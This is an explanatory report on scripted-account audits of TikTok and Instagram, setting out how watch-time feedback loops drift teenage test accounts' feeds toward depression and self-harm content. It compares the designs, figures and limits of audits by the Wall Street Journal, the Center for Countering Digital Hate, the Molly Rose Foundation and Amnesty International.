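# Scripted-account audits of TikTok and Instagram: how feeds drift toward sad and self-harm content without a user's mood

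## What is a scripted-account audit, and in what two ways could a feed grow sadder?

A scripted-account audit is an outside test of the software that chooses what people see on a social media app. Researchers open an account that poses as an ordinary user, often a teenager, give it a fixed rule for which videos to watch or skip, and record what the app shows it over the following minutes or days. Journalists, campaign groups and academics have run such tests on TikTok, a short-video app, and Instagram, a photo app that also has a short-video feed. In the tests discussed here, the rule made the account stay longer on sad videos than on others, and the feeds filled with videos about depression and self-harm. A person's feed could change this way because the person has grown sadder and now watches sadder things, but a script has no mood, so its feed must change for some other reason.

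Public concern about such feeds is older than most of the tests. In January 2019 the family of Molly Russell, a British girl who had died in November 2017 at the age of 14, spoke publicly about the material she had come across online, as their solicitors, Leigh Day (2019), recorded at the time. Her inquest, which ended in September 2022, remains the best-known case. The coroner found that Molly had a depressive illness and that the platforms' algorithms had at times produced "binge periods" of images, clips and text, some of which she had not requested. He concluded that this material had probably harmed her mental health and had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", in remarks that The Independent's *Molly Russell inquest* (2022) prints in full. He named both the illness and the online content, and did not divide the effect between them. Of the 16,300 posts that she saved,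 shared or liked on Instagram in her last six months, 2,100, or about 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell: What did we learn from the inquest?*

The case also showed how hard it is to reconstruct a feed afterwards. In Leigh Day's *A family's battle against the tech giants*, the family's lawyer recalls that Meta, which owns Instagram, redacted much of what it disclosed and withheld more than 1,200 posts until less than a month before the inquest. A researcher with a test account does not have to wait for the company's records.

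### How the app picks the next video

A recommender system is software that ranks items by how likely a particular user is to respond to them. TikTok uses one to fill the For You feed, the app's main screen, where the user swipes through an endless series of videos. TikTok's public guide describes a cycle that begins when the system retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation. For each video, the system estimates how likely the account is to like it, share it, finish it, skip it or spend a certain amount of time on it. It combines these probabilities into a single score, sorts the videos by score, replaces some that are too similar to each other and shows the user the top of the list. Whatever the user does next, including letting a video play, becomes data for the next round.

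This cycle centres on the estimate, the system's running prediction of what an account will watch. The estimate describes the account's behaviour and may be right or wrong about the person behind it. TikTok's published list of signals, which the company says is incomplete, contains no direct measure of how a user feels.

The system has little data on a new account. TikTok (2023) explains that users who choose no categories of interest start with a general feed of popular videos, and that their first likes, comments and replays prompt an early round of recommendations. The system also uses other people's histories. If two accounts have responded to the same two videos and one has also responded to a third, the system becomes more likely to recommend the third video to the other account. It also mixes in videos that do not match an account's history, for variety and to find out what else people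 like. So an account that has never shown any interest in sadness can still be shown a sad video, and the time it spends on that video will affect later recommendations.

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes much the same sequence for Reels, Instagram's short videos. The system gathers candidates, cuts them to about 100, makes its predictions and ranks the results. Two of those predictions are only about watch time. One is whether the user will watch less than three seconds of a reel, and the other is whether the user will watch it for longer than 95% of people watched reels of the same length.

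Watch time is how long an account stays on a video. Unlike a like or a follow, it can't be withheld, because even someone who never presses a button stays longer on some videos than on others. Researchers call this an implicit signal. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok starts by drawing inferences from such signals, whereas new users on many other services start by choosing whom to follow.

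Watch time is probably not the strongest signal. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), Boeker and Urman found in 2022 that following an account personalised a TikTok feed the most, ahead of likes and watch time. But watch time alone does seem to be enough to shift recommendations, at least on YouTube Shorts, a similar service. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared simulated viewers who watched every video for the same short time with viewers whose watch time depended on their interest in a geopolitical theme. Recommendations moved further towards the theme for the second group.

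This is why the audits rely on watch time. Pressing "like" on sad videos would amount to asking for more of them, so a script that only lingers comes closer to testing what happens to people who just pause.

### Where the method comes from

The word "audit" in this field comes from research on housing discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to test whether landlords treated people differently by race. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent job applications under different names, so that a difference in replies could be attributed to the name. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests of internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*. They argued that reading a platform's code would not be enough, even if the company released it, because what a ranking program does depends on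 the data it receives. Researchers would have to feed it inputs and look at what comes out.

They described five designs, including the "sock puppet audit", in which computer programs impersonate users, typically through false accounts. They feared that US law on unauthorised computer access would make this design unworkable in many important cases. They preferred to recruit large numbers of real people as testers, but researchers went on to use sock puppet audits anyway.

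A scripted account is a research account, run by software or by a person following fixed rules, that poses as an ordinary user. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), programs scrolled the For You feed for an hour a day over 15 days. A second program checked whether each video matched the account's assigned interest, and the first skipped those that didn't after one or two seconds. TikTok might have identified an instant skip as automated, and it might have counted a longer stay as interest. Kaplan and colleagues ran the actual mobile app on simulated Android phones, playing videos on the chosen topic to the end and skipping all others after a random interval of 0.2 to 2 seconds.

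A person can also apply the rule by hand, staying on every video of a chosen kind and swiping past the rest. People are better than most software at recognising a sad video, particularly when the caption doesn't indicate that it is sad, but they follow rules less consistently. Sandvig and colleagues mention an old complaint about in-person audits, that researchers who expect a certain kind of discrimination may subtly produce it. Someone who expects a feed to turn dark could similarly influence it by lingering on videos they should skip. Sandvig and colleagues also doubt that a handful of human testers could generate enough data to say much about a large platform.

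### The estimate loop and the mood loop

In the estimate loop, the videos on the screen produce watch time, watch time changes the app's estimate of what the user will watch, and the estimate changes which videos come next. Suppose a nurse takes a professional interest in videos about illness and grief. She watches each of them for half a minute and most other videos for a few seconds. In her first week on the app she sees only a handful. Because she watches them for longer, the app raises its estimate that she will watch another and shows her more, which gives her more chances to watch them at length. After a month they make up a good part of her feed, though her habits and mood have not changed.

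A student who usually swipes past sad videos might watch one to the end after a bad week and feel a little worse. Because he feels worse, he also stays for the next one, which he would have skipped a month earlier, and his mood drops further. This is the mood loop, in which videos change how a person feels and that feeling changes which videos the person lingers on next.

The student's mood has no direct line to the ranking software. It affects his feed only once it lengthens his watch time, and from there it takes the same route as the nurse's curiosity. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, supply notation that makes the difference exact. Write θ for what a person is really interested in, x for the behaviour that the system records, ŷ for the prediction it computes from x, and d for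 the decision about what to show. The two loops are then:

- estimate loop: d → x → ŷ → d
- mood loop: d → θ → x → ŷ → d

Pagan and colleagues call the first a "feature" feedback loop and the second an "individual" one. Viewing time is one of their examples of the first. It depends on what the system has already suggested, so the loop occurs even if the suggestions don't change the person's interests. Their θ stands for interests and opinions. Extending it to mood is a modest step, because a low mood affects a feed only by changing what holds a person's attention. An earlier theoretical paper, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), makes a similar distinction. It uses "echo chamber" only when repeated exposure reinforces a user's interest, and "filter bubble" to mean only that a system serves a limited selection.

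Neither loop has to end badly. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues of a platform with 1,000 users, the system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, but the feature loop reduced the error to nearly zero as the system gathered more data. In a separate run, the individual loop drove people's interests apart towards the extremes. An estimate loop can therefore make the system's estimate of an account's interests more accurate. If a script watches every sad video to the end, an accurate estimate will favour sad videos, so some movement of the feed in that direction is expected. An audit can show how far and how fast the feed moves, and what the videos contain.

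Experimental evidence suggests that something like the mood loop exists in people, though it comes from web pages, not video feeds. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) had 102 participants read two web pages that were either negative or neutral in tone. Those who read the negative pages reported a worse mood afterwards. When everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, the negative group chose pages with more negative text, a moderate difference. The participants picked these pages themselves, so a mood loop apparently does not need a recommender system that learns from watch time. The experiment did not test whether such a system makes the loop stronger.

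The nurse's feed and the student's feed both get sadder, and a list of the videos each saw would not show which loop caused this. Many real users are presumably in both loops. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes a 21-year-old student in Manila, diagnosed with bipolar disorder, whom it calls Luis. He estimated that about 80% of his TikTok feed concerned mental health when he felt low. He also said that a single video that caught his attention, even one he disliked, brought more of the same the next time he opened the app. The first remark suggests that his mood affected his feed, and the second suggests that TikTok's estimate of what he would watch did too, but nobody could separate the two effects by looking only at his feed.

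### What a fixed rule removes

A scripted account separates them by removing the mood loop. Its rule for lingering, θ in the notation above, is a line of code that stays the same throughout the audit, whatever videos the account plays, so there is no arrow from d to θ. Amnesty International makes the same point about the automated 13-year-old in its own audit, writing that the user scrolling through the videos "doesn't feel anything".

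An account's lingering ratio is the time it spends on a sad video divided by the time it spends on any other video. A script that watches 30-second sad videos to the end and leaves everything else after 1.5 seconds has a ratio of 20, and for videos of that length the ratio will still be 20 a week later. The student's ratio might start near 1 and climb as his mood falls. If the script's feed still fills with sad videos, a change in the viewer can't have caused it, so the remaining explanation is the system's changing estimate of the account.

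When a person operates the account, the mood loop is absent only to the extent that the person follows the rule, since an hour of bleak videos may affect a researcher's timing as it would anyone's. A feed can also become sadder for reasons unrelated to the account, such as a public tragedy that makes the whole platform sadder that week. Researchers therefore need to know the base rate, which is how much of the feed a subject takes up when the account has shown no interest in it. Drift is a rise over time in the share of a feed that is about one subject. It suggests that the estimate is the cause when it appears in the account that lingers but not in an otherwise similar account that skips everything.

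## What did journalists and campaign groups find when they ran such accounts?

A Wall Street Journal audit made scripted accounts widely known. In July 2021 the newspaper published a 13-minute video about more than 100 automated accounts, or bots, that it had run on TikTok. *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures Out Your Deepest Desires* (Barry, Cart and colleagues, 2021) concluded that TikTok could work out what a user wanted solely from how long they lingered on each video.

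The Journal gave every bot an age, a location and a set of interests, but never entered the interests in the app. According to 9to5Mac, a technology news site that quotes the narration of the Journal's video at length, software checked each TikTok video for hashtags or images that matched the bot's interests. When it found a match, the bot stopped scrolling to watch, and it replayed some videos. TikTok could learn about an interest only from how long the bot spent on each video.

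### One bot's route to a sad feed

A bot named kentucky_96 had sadness and depression as its interests. It first lingered on its 15th video, less than three minutes after it began, when it watched twice a 35-second clip about losing people from one's life. Those 70 seconds were about seven times its average of just under ten seconds per video over its first 224 videos.

Twenty-three videos and roughly four minutes later, TikTok recommended another sad video, about a breakup. More videos with high view counts followed. The bot then kept watching video 57, about heartbreak, and video 60, about emotional pain.

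Up to this point, the bot's choices fitted an interest in either depression or failed romance. About 80 videos and 15 minutes in, TikTok began to show it more videos about relationships. The bot swiped past clips about missing an ex, moving on and keeping a lover's interest, but stopped for one about mental health, one with a hashtag about depression and several about anxiety. By video 224, after about 36 minutes of total watch time, videos about depression and mental health struggles outnumbered those about relationships. From then on, 93% of the videos TikTok showed the bot were about sadness or depression.

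The detour through relationships is good evidence for the estimate loop. The bot followed the same rule at video 80 as at video 15, so the feed almost certainly swung towards breakups and then away from them because TikTok's estimate of the account changed. Skipping seems to have mattered as well as lingering, because the bot ruled out the wrong interest by skipping the relationship videos.

The 93% figure is easier to misread. It describes the feed after it had settled, not the whole run, and it comes from a bot that never got bored or distracted. The Journal's results also include no matching account that skipped everything, so there is no proper base rate for comparison. Two of the bot's first 38 videos were sad, which suggests a base rate of roughly 5%, though the sample is tiny.

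The other bots' feeds also narrowed, from popular videos about anything to less-viewed videos about the interests the Journal had assigned them. Many narrowed this far in under two hours, and some in under 40 minutes. This is some evidence that the sad feed was not just a result of TikTok being full of sad videos that summer, because the other feeds should then have filled with them too. TikTok objected that the bots did not behave like real users. That affects how far the result applies to people, but a bot is enough to show that the mechanism exists.

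A follow-up that December was closer to an experiment. *WSJ's deep dive into eating disorder rabbit holes on TikTok* (Roth, 2021) describes 12 bots with a stated age of 13 that spent time on videos about weight loss, alcohol or gambling. When one of them abruptly switched from gambling videos to lingering on weight-loss videos, TikTok quickly recommended more videos about weight loss. Because the same account watched both kinds of video, its age and location can't explain the change.

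The totals from that follow-up are large but less useful for measuring drift. Of 255,000 videos the bots watched, 32,700 (about 13%) had text that matched the Journal's weight-loss keywords, and 11,615 (about 5%) matched keywords about eating disorders. These figures combine bots with different interests, so they don't show how much of any single feed such videos came to fill. Keyword matching also can't distinguish a video that encourages an eating disorder from one about recovery. The Journal tried to narrow the count by searching for combinations of words that suggested a video presented eating disorders as normal, and found 4,402 matches.

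The day before the Journal published, TikTok announced that it was working on ways to avoid recommending too much of certain kinds of content, including extreme dieting. The 2021 results therefore describe a system that TikTok has since said it would change.

### When does a feed count as a rabbit hole?

Reporters and campaigners often call such a feed a "rabbit hole", usually without saying how much of it must be about one subject. The Journal gave the term a working definition in a later investigation, from late 2023, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The Journal counted a bot as being in a rabbit hole if more than half of its videos were about the war in Israel and Gaza, on a rolling average of the previous 25 videos and the next 25.

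Write *r* = 1 for a video about the subject and *r* = 0 for any other. If the current video, number *i*, counts as well, the window holds 51 videos, and the account is in a rabbit hole at video *i* when

(*r*ᵢ₋₂₅ + … + *r*ᵢ + … + *r*ᵢ₊₂₅) / 51 > 1/2,

which takes at least 26 videos about the subject. Five war videos in a row would not be enough. A feed like that of kentucky_96, at 93%, would have about 47 in an average window. Because the window looks forwards as well as backwards, it dates a sudden change in the feed to about the right video, but researchers can apply it only after they have recorded what came next.

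The Journal ran eight accounts with a stated age of 13, which paused on videos about the war but did not search for anything or follow anyone. Five were in a rabbit hole of war videos within 100 videos of the first one, and two more were within 250. On one account, the first war video was the 58th that TikTok showed. The Journal put another account in Restricted Mode, a TikTok setting meant to limit content that may not suit all audiences, but war videos soon took up almost all of that feed too.

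These feeds were more frightening than sad, and the base rate is a bigger problem here than it was for kentucky_96. The war dominated the news that autumn, so any new account might have received a fair number of videos about it, but those videos are less likely to have made up more than half of an ordinary feed. The threshold is arbitrary but explicit, and anyone with a list of the videos in the order they appeared can apply it.

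### Likes, usernames and the first 30 minutes

A year after the Journal's first reports, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested what TikTok shows new teenage accounts in their first 30 minutes. *Deadly by Design* (2022) used eight accounts with a stated age of 13, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Researchers operated each account by hand, with a new email address and a fresh installation of the app, and recorded the screen. They watched any video about body image, mental health or eating disorders for ten seconds and liked it, and scrolled past everything else immediately.

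The likes make this a different test from the Journal's, because the result can't show what lingering would have done by itself.

The report's best-known numbers are its fastest times, not averages. One account received a video discussing suicide after 2 minutes and 38 seconds, which the report rounds to 2.6 minutes, and the first eating-disorder video on any ordinary account came within 8 minutes. The four accounts with ordinary usernames received only six videos about self-harm or suicide between them in two hours of combined viewing. With so few, an early one may have been part of the general mix that new accounts get rather than a response to anything the researchers had done.

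The other four accounts had usernames containing a phrase about losing weight. The Center chose this design because earlier research on Instagram had found that people in communities that promote eating disorders often pick usernames with related words. The two groups received the following numbers of videos:

| Category | Four accounts with ordinary usernames | Four accounts with weight-loss usernames |
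|---|---:|---:|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |
| Total | 220 | 375 |

The Center's claim that "vulnerable" accounts received 12 times as many self-harm and suicide videos comes from the fourth row (74 against 6). The Center concludes that TikTok identifies a user's vulnerability and takes advantage of it.

All eight accounts in that comparison followed the same rule and paused on the chosen videos. The intended difference between the two groups was the account name. The comparison therefore doesn't test the effect of pausing, because neither group shows how often such videos would appear without it.

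The usernames are also unlikely to explain the gap. If TikTok's system had treated the usernames as a sign of interest in weight loss, these accounts would probably have received more videos about weight and appearance. They received a fifth as many, and the number of eating-disorder videos barely differed. The increase was in content about mental health, self-harm and suicide, which the usernames did not mention.

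Chance, amplified by the estimate loop, could produce the same pattern. Suppose one account happens to receive three videos about anxiety in its first few minutes and another receives three about diets. The researchers like all six, the two estimates move apart, and half an hour later the feeds look quite different even if the names had no effect. With four accounts in each group, a few such early accidents could explain much of the difference. The researchers would need more accounts, or repeated runs with the names swapped, to tell whether the names had an effect.

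The report's better evidence of drift is a single comparison within the group with weight-loss usernames. Videos about mental health rose from 6% of the feed in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten, while the researchers' rule stayed the same. However, the category covered anxieties and insecurities as well as mental health conditions. The Center did not separate helpful videos from harmful ones, because it could not always judge a video's intent and thought that even well-meant videos could cause distress.

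The same group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, returned to the subject in late 2026 with *The Looks Trap*. Faisal (2026), in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes*, reports that researchers ran six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. "Looksmaxxing" is an online trend in which young men try to change their appearance, sometimes by dangerous means. For two hours, the accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and they received 6,781 posts. One account received content about suicide or self-harm within five minutes, and such recommendations were 19 times as frequent in the second hour as in the first.

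The 19-fold rise may overstate the drift, because the researchers seem to have changed the script along the way. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page about the investigation, says the increase came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". If so, some of the rise was a response to the accounts' new behaviour, and we can't tell from the figure how far the feed would have drifted under a constant script.

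The results also varied a lot between accounts. Three of the six ended in what the researchers called a rabbit hole of suicide and self-harm content, while one received no such posts. This variation is another reason to be cautious about the 2022 comparison between two groups of four accounts.

### How full is a feed that already leans this way?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from TikTok. The main source for Instagram is *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after Molly Russell. The charity did most of its analysis in May and June 2025, weeks before new British rules on protecting children online took effect. It reported that 97% of the Instagram Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos recommended to its accounts were potentially harmful.

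The Molly Rose Foundation had already used these accounts, registered to a 15-year-old girl in the UK, from November 2024 to March 2025 to collect popular posts under hashtags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression. The foundation acknowledges in its report that this "trained" the platforms' systems on the researchers' interest. The researchers then watched and classified 300 Reels and 342 videos from the For You feed, one after another.

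The charity counted a video as likely to be harmful if it promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, referred to a method of suicide, or referred to suicidal or self-harm thoughts. It also counted videos with themes of intense hopelessness, misery and despair if watching many of them could pose a greater risk. Most of the videos qualified because of this cumulative risk, not because a single viewing seemed dangerous.

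Instagram's overall figure depends heavily on the last criterion. Of the 300 Reels, 97% showed intense depression, misery or despair, the same share as were judged harmful overall. 44% referred to suicidal or self-harm thoughts, 20% referred to a method, and 8% promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm. A Reel could fall into more than one group. So "97% harmful" means that almost every Reel was bleak, and that a large minority were explicitly about suicide or self-harm. The explicit share was higher on TikTok, where 55% of the videos judged harmful referred to suicidal or self-harm thoughts or behaviour.

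A feed like this is worrying whatever produced it, particularly on an account with a stated age of 15. But the audit measures how full a feed is after priming, not how it got that way. It has no starting share, no record of the share rising and no comparison account that had never looked at such posts. The researchers also repeatedly gave the recommended posts "positive" feedback, using a prompt where users can choose whether to see more. Instagram responds to such feedback with a message promising similar content for the next 30 days. If the researchers gave some of that feedback before or during the count of Reels, it would have helped to keep the share high.

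The charity ran a similar test of Instagram in 2023 and found that 99 of 100 Reels were harmful. It takes the small fall to 97% as a sign that Teen Accounts, the restricted accounts that Instagram introduced for teenagers in September 2024, had made little difference overall. A fall of two percentage points between samples of 100 and 300 could easily be chance, so the data are consistent with no overall change. They do suggest that Instagram's protections had not stopped a primed account from being shown almost nothing but bleak videos.

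The researchers judged 47% of the most popular posts under the chosen hashtags to be harmful on Instagram and 66% on TikTok, well below the shares in the recommended feeds. Posts offering peer support or advice on wellbeing appeared regularly under the TikTok hashtags but only once in the For You feed. This suggests that the recommender systems made the feeds bleaker than the popular posts on the same subjects, though the researchers' earlier viewing may account for some of the difference if they had spent more time on the harmful posts.

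In *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens*, Galvin reports that Meta called the methodology "limited". The charity itself says it did not try to imitate how teenagers use the apps, and that its results do not necessarily represent what a typical child with these interests would receive. It aimed to test whether the platforms' safeguards would interrupt such a feed, and a primed account is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

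### Search results are a different test

A test from May 2026 is easy to confuse with these audits, but it examined search results. In *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026), the campaign group People vs Big Tech describes four new British accounts with a stated age of 13. Researchers first turned on Restricted Mode, then searched for everyday words about thinness or sadness, and later for terms directly connected with eating disorders or self-harm. They looked at the results for between 10 and 30 minutes per account and found posts that glorified eating disorders and self-harm. On one account, TikTok also suggested a further search about self-harm.

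This is evidence that Restricted Mode failed to filter harmful search results, but not evidence about drift, because the researchers searched for each subject by name and looked only at the results. An app that stored nothing about its users could have returned the same posts. The Journal's war test comes closer to showing how Restricted Mode affects a feed, though it used only one account and covered a different subject.

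Searches can still influence a feed later on. In *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void*, Little (2025) describes one new account that Media Matters, an American media watchdog, used to search for ordinary weight-loss phrases. Within a few days, its For You feed had filled with videos that encouraged eating disorders. The article gives examples but no counts and has no comparison account, so it can't show how much the feed changed. It does suggest that a feed can move from a common subject to a related, more dangerous one that nobody searched for.

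Most of these tests lacked a matched account that did not linger, which Amnesty International's 2023 audit would come closer to providing. Their designs and results compare as follows:

| Audit | Platform | Accounts | Script | Time course | Main result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, July 2021 | TikTok | More than 100 bots; the sad one was kentucky_96 | Watch and sometimes replay videos that match an assigned interest | 224 videos, about 36 minutes | 93% of later videos about sadness or depression | No matched account; bots with other interests |
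| Roth on the Wall Street Journal, December 2021 | TikTok | 12 bots, stated age 13 | Spend time on weight-loss, alcohol or gambling videos | Feed followed one bot's switch of interest quickly | 32,700 of 255,000 videos matched weight-loss keywords | None; one bot before and after its switch |
| Wall Street Journal, late 2023, in To Vima | TikTok | 8 bots, stated age 13 | Pause on war videos | Counted from the first war video | 5 of 8 in a rabbit hole within 100 videos | None |
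| Center for Countering Digital Hate, December 2022 | TikTok | 8, stated age 13 | Watch relevant videos for 10 seconds and like them; skip the rest | First 30 minutes | Suicide content at 2.6 minutes at the earliest; 74 self-harm and suicide videos against 6 | Different usernames, same behaviour |
| *The Looks Trap*, late 2026, in Faisal | TikTok | 6, posing as boys aged 13 | Pause on and like appearance videos; script apparently changed midway | 2 hours | 19 times as many self-harm and suicide posts in the second hour | None |
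| Molly Rose Foundation, August 2025 | Instagram and TikTok | Accounts posing as a girl aged 15, already primed | Watch recommended videos in a row | No record of the rise | 97% of 300 Reels and 96% of 342 TikTok videos judged harmful | None unprimed |
| Little, Media Matters, July 2025 | TikTok | 1 | Search for weight-loss phrases, then view the feed | A few days | Feed filled with videos encouraging eating disorders; no counts | None |
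| People vs Big Tech, May 2026 | TikTok search | 4, stated age 13, Restricted Mode on | Type searches and view the results | 10 to 30 minutes | Harmful posts in search results; feed not tested | None |

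## What did Amnesty's comparison groups add in 2023?

In June and July 2023, Amnesty International ran one set of accounts that lingered on videos about mental health and another that lingered on videos about pets, travel and other everyday subjects. The second set served as a comparison group, which most earlier tests lacked. Amnesty had technical help from the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, an American project that builds tools for studying online platforms, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms.

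The researchers set up 40 automated accounts for fictional 13-year-olds with birth dates in May 2010, 20 in the United States and 20 in Kenya. Each account scrolled the For You feed for just under an hour a day for ten days, at roughly 200 videos an hour. The Kenyan accounts connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country. TikTok disabled nine of them before their last session, so the analysis covers 31 accounts.

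Software checked each video's description and hashtags against a list of terms. If any matched, the account watched the video twice. Otherwise, it skipped it. The accounts never liked, commented, searched or followed, because the researchers did not want to promote harmful posts to other users. Rewatching was therefore their only signal of interest, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate had combined lingering on videos with liking them.

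The accounts followed four scripts:

- **Broad:** rewatch anything that matched a list of 150 terms connected with mental health, which included general vocabulary, misspellings and code words.
- **Narrowing:** use the same 150 terms for the first half of the audit, then only 64 of them, which trial runs had linked to openly depressive or self-harm content.
- **Mixed:** rewatch anything that matched the 150 mental-health terms or a second list of 480 terms about general interests, such as animals, gardening and comedy.
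- **General:** rewatch only videos that matched the 480 general terms.

The general accounts provide an imperfect base rate. A feed filling up with dog videos has less room for everything else, so these accounts may have received fewer sad videos than an account with no interests would. A comparison with such an account is hard to get. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, tried to run accounts with no interests, but TikTok removed them during the experiment.

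### How far the feeds moved apart

In the US, the share of mental-health videos in the broad and narrowing groups' TikTok feeds rose to a peak of 40 to 55% between day five and day eight. It stayed under 10% in the mixed and general groups' feeds.

| Script | US accounts | Kenyan accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Group peak of 40–55%; at least 20% over the whole audit | Rose over the first days |
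| Narrowing | Group peak of 40–55%, then a fall after the switch on day 5 | Steadier after the switch, but only two accounts survived |
| Mixed | Under 1% over the whole audit | 0.4–1.4% |
| General | 2–4% in three of five accounts | 0.6–0.7% |

The gap between the broad and general accounts is the audit's best evidence that lingering causes drift. Both groups watched some videos twice and skipped the rest, and the researchers ran them on the same dates and at the same times as far as they could. The groups differed in which videos they watched twice.

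More surprisingly, the mixed accounts' feeds did not drift towards mental health, although these accounts rewatched every mental-health video that the broad accounts would have rewatched. In the US, they received fewer such videos than some of the general accounts, which ignored mental-health videos. So lingering on sad videos isn't enough to fill a feed with them. What else the account lingers on also matters, because all candidate videos compete for the same places in the ranking. Amnesty International points out that the mixed script had three times as many general terms as mental-health terms, and that TikTok probably had far more videos about general interests.

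A later experiment found a similar effect with other subjects. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, accounts began by watching 25 videos about cooking and 25 about a divisive topic, then continued to watch and like both. Cooking took over, and videos about vaccines, climate change and the flat-earth theory almost disappeared. Other accounts began with the divisive topic alone and watched cooking videos only as they came up. For these accounts, US politics stayed ahead of cooking for the whole 15 days, but vaccines did not. Hashtags about US politics and vaccines were similarly popular, so supply can't be the whole explanation for that difference. Supply may not fully explain the results for the mixed accounts either. TikTok says that it limits runs of videos about sadness, and such a limit might have more effect when the system has plenty of other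 things to recommend to an account.

### What was in the videos

Matching terms is a crude way to find harmful videos, so the researchers also used human reviewers. They took 20-minute samples from the first, sixth and tenth days of four accounts, one on the broad script and one on the narrowing script in each country. Three reviewers classified each of the 540 videos by majority vote. The share they judged potentially harmful rose from 17% on day one to 44% on day ten.

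The 147 videos classed as "potentially harmful" varied widely. In 68 of them, people talked about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 15 glamorised or trivialised such experiences, and five encouraged self-harm or suicide, explained how to do it or mentioned plans for it. As with the Molly Rose Foundation's count, the concern is mostly about the possible combined effect of many such videos. Some viewers may find a frank account of depression helpful, and the reviewers could not tell from their categories how a particular viewer would respond.

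The hand count can also be used to check the claim in Amnesty International's summary that after five to six hours almost one in two videos was both about mental health and potentially harmful. In the sample, reviewers judged 62% of videos with a listed term and 18% of those without one to be harmful. If those rates held at the peak, when 40 to 55% of videos had a listed term, about 36 to 42% of the feed would have been potentially harmful. The claim is a little high, but not by enough to change the overall finding.

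The reviewers did not classify any videos from the mixed or general accounts used for comparison, so nobody knows what share of those feeds they would have called harmful.

### The feed when the script narrowed

The narrowing script was meant to imitate a child who moves on to more extreme posts once TikTok offers them. In the US, however, the share of mental-health videos fell after the switch on day five.

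The likely reason is that the accounts had almost nothing left to rewatch. In four of the five, fewer than 1% of recommended videos matched the narrow list both before and after the switch, or at most about two videos in an hour-long session. Amnesty International suggests that, without a usable signal, the system probably relied on other information instead, such as trending topics.

The fall is what one would expect if the estimate needs steady reinforcement, since the accounts still had five days of heavy interest in mental health on record. But the accounts both stopped rewatching most mental-health videos and began to skip them, and skipping is evidence against an interest, not just a lack of evidence for one. Either change could have caused the fall by altering the estimate, and neither requires a change of mood. Luis, the student in Manila, said that his own feed stayed sad on days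 when he was happy.

The result is weak evidence that TikTok would protect a child who sought out bleaker material. According to Amnesty International, some of the most extreme posts about self-harm and suicide had no description or hashtags, so the script could not recognise them and would have skipped them. A child could tell what these posts were about by watching them.

In Kenya, the share of mental-health videos stayed steadier after the switch for the two remaining accounts on this script. One of them already had a feed heavily weighted towards the subject, which may have kept the recommendations coming. It is hard to conclude more from only two accounts.

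### Same script, different feeds

The five US accounts on the broad script should have behaved identically, but their feeds differed. Four had days on which more than 60% of the videos were about mental health, while the fifth never reached 45%. The timing of the first peak varied even more. Some accounts reached it after 500 to 600 videos, on the second or third day, while others took 1,500 to 2,000 videos, and one did not reach it until day eight.

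A change of mood can't explain a threefold difference between accounts that ran the same program, with the same rule and no difference in username. The likely cause is a chance event early on, of the kind that might also explain the gap between the Center for Countering Digital Hate's two groups of accounts.

Baumann and colleagues found the same thing with less troubling subjects. Between June and August 2024, they ran 42 US accounts, with 14 assigned an interest in gaming, 14 in food and 14 in both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags. If the video matched the account's interest, the account rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. Over about a week, gaming made up 53 to 92% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts, and food made up 37 to 86% of those shown to the food accounts.

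Changes in TikTok over the summer may explain some of that spread, but accounts that started on the same day also diverged. Two food accounts that began on 12 June finished at 50% and 75%. Two accounts with interests in both food and gaming began on 16 July. One ended up with 81% food and less than 1% gaming, and the other with 79% gaming and 1% food.

If one teenager's feed shifts to sad videos in two days and another's takes more than a week, the first teenager is not necessarily sadder, or even more interested in them.

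### Three accounts run by hand

Amnesty International also had a researcher run three new accounts by hand for an hour each, with locations set to Kenya, the Philippines and the US. All three had a stated age of 13. The researcher watched posts about sadness or mental health two or three times and skipped the others.

These feeds changed much faster. The US account's fourth video was sad, and from the 20th video, less than three minutes in, 57% were about mental health. At least nine posts in that hour romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide. The Philippine account got its first relevant video after 67 seconds, and from the 12th minute 58% of its videos were about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide. The Kenyan account took 20 minutes to change, but the share was 72% over the remaining 40 minutes. None of that account's mental-health videos came from a professional or a recognised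 organisation.

AI Forensics' *TikTok's Role in Youth Mental Health* (2023) shortens the Philippine result to "over half of the recommendations in 12 minutes". The figure covers recommendations made after the first 12 minutes, although the wording could be taken to describe those minutes. The researchers also seem to have chosen each starting point after seeing where the feed had changed, which makes the change look sharper and the later share higher than a fixed interval would.

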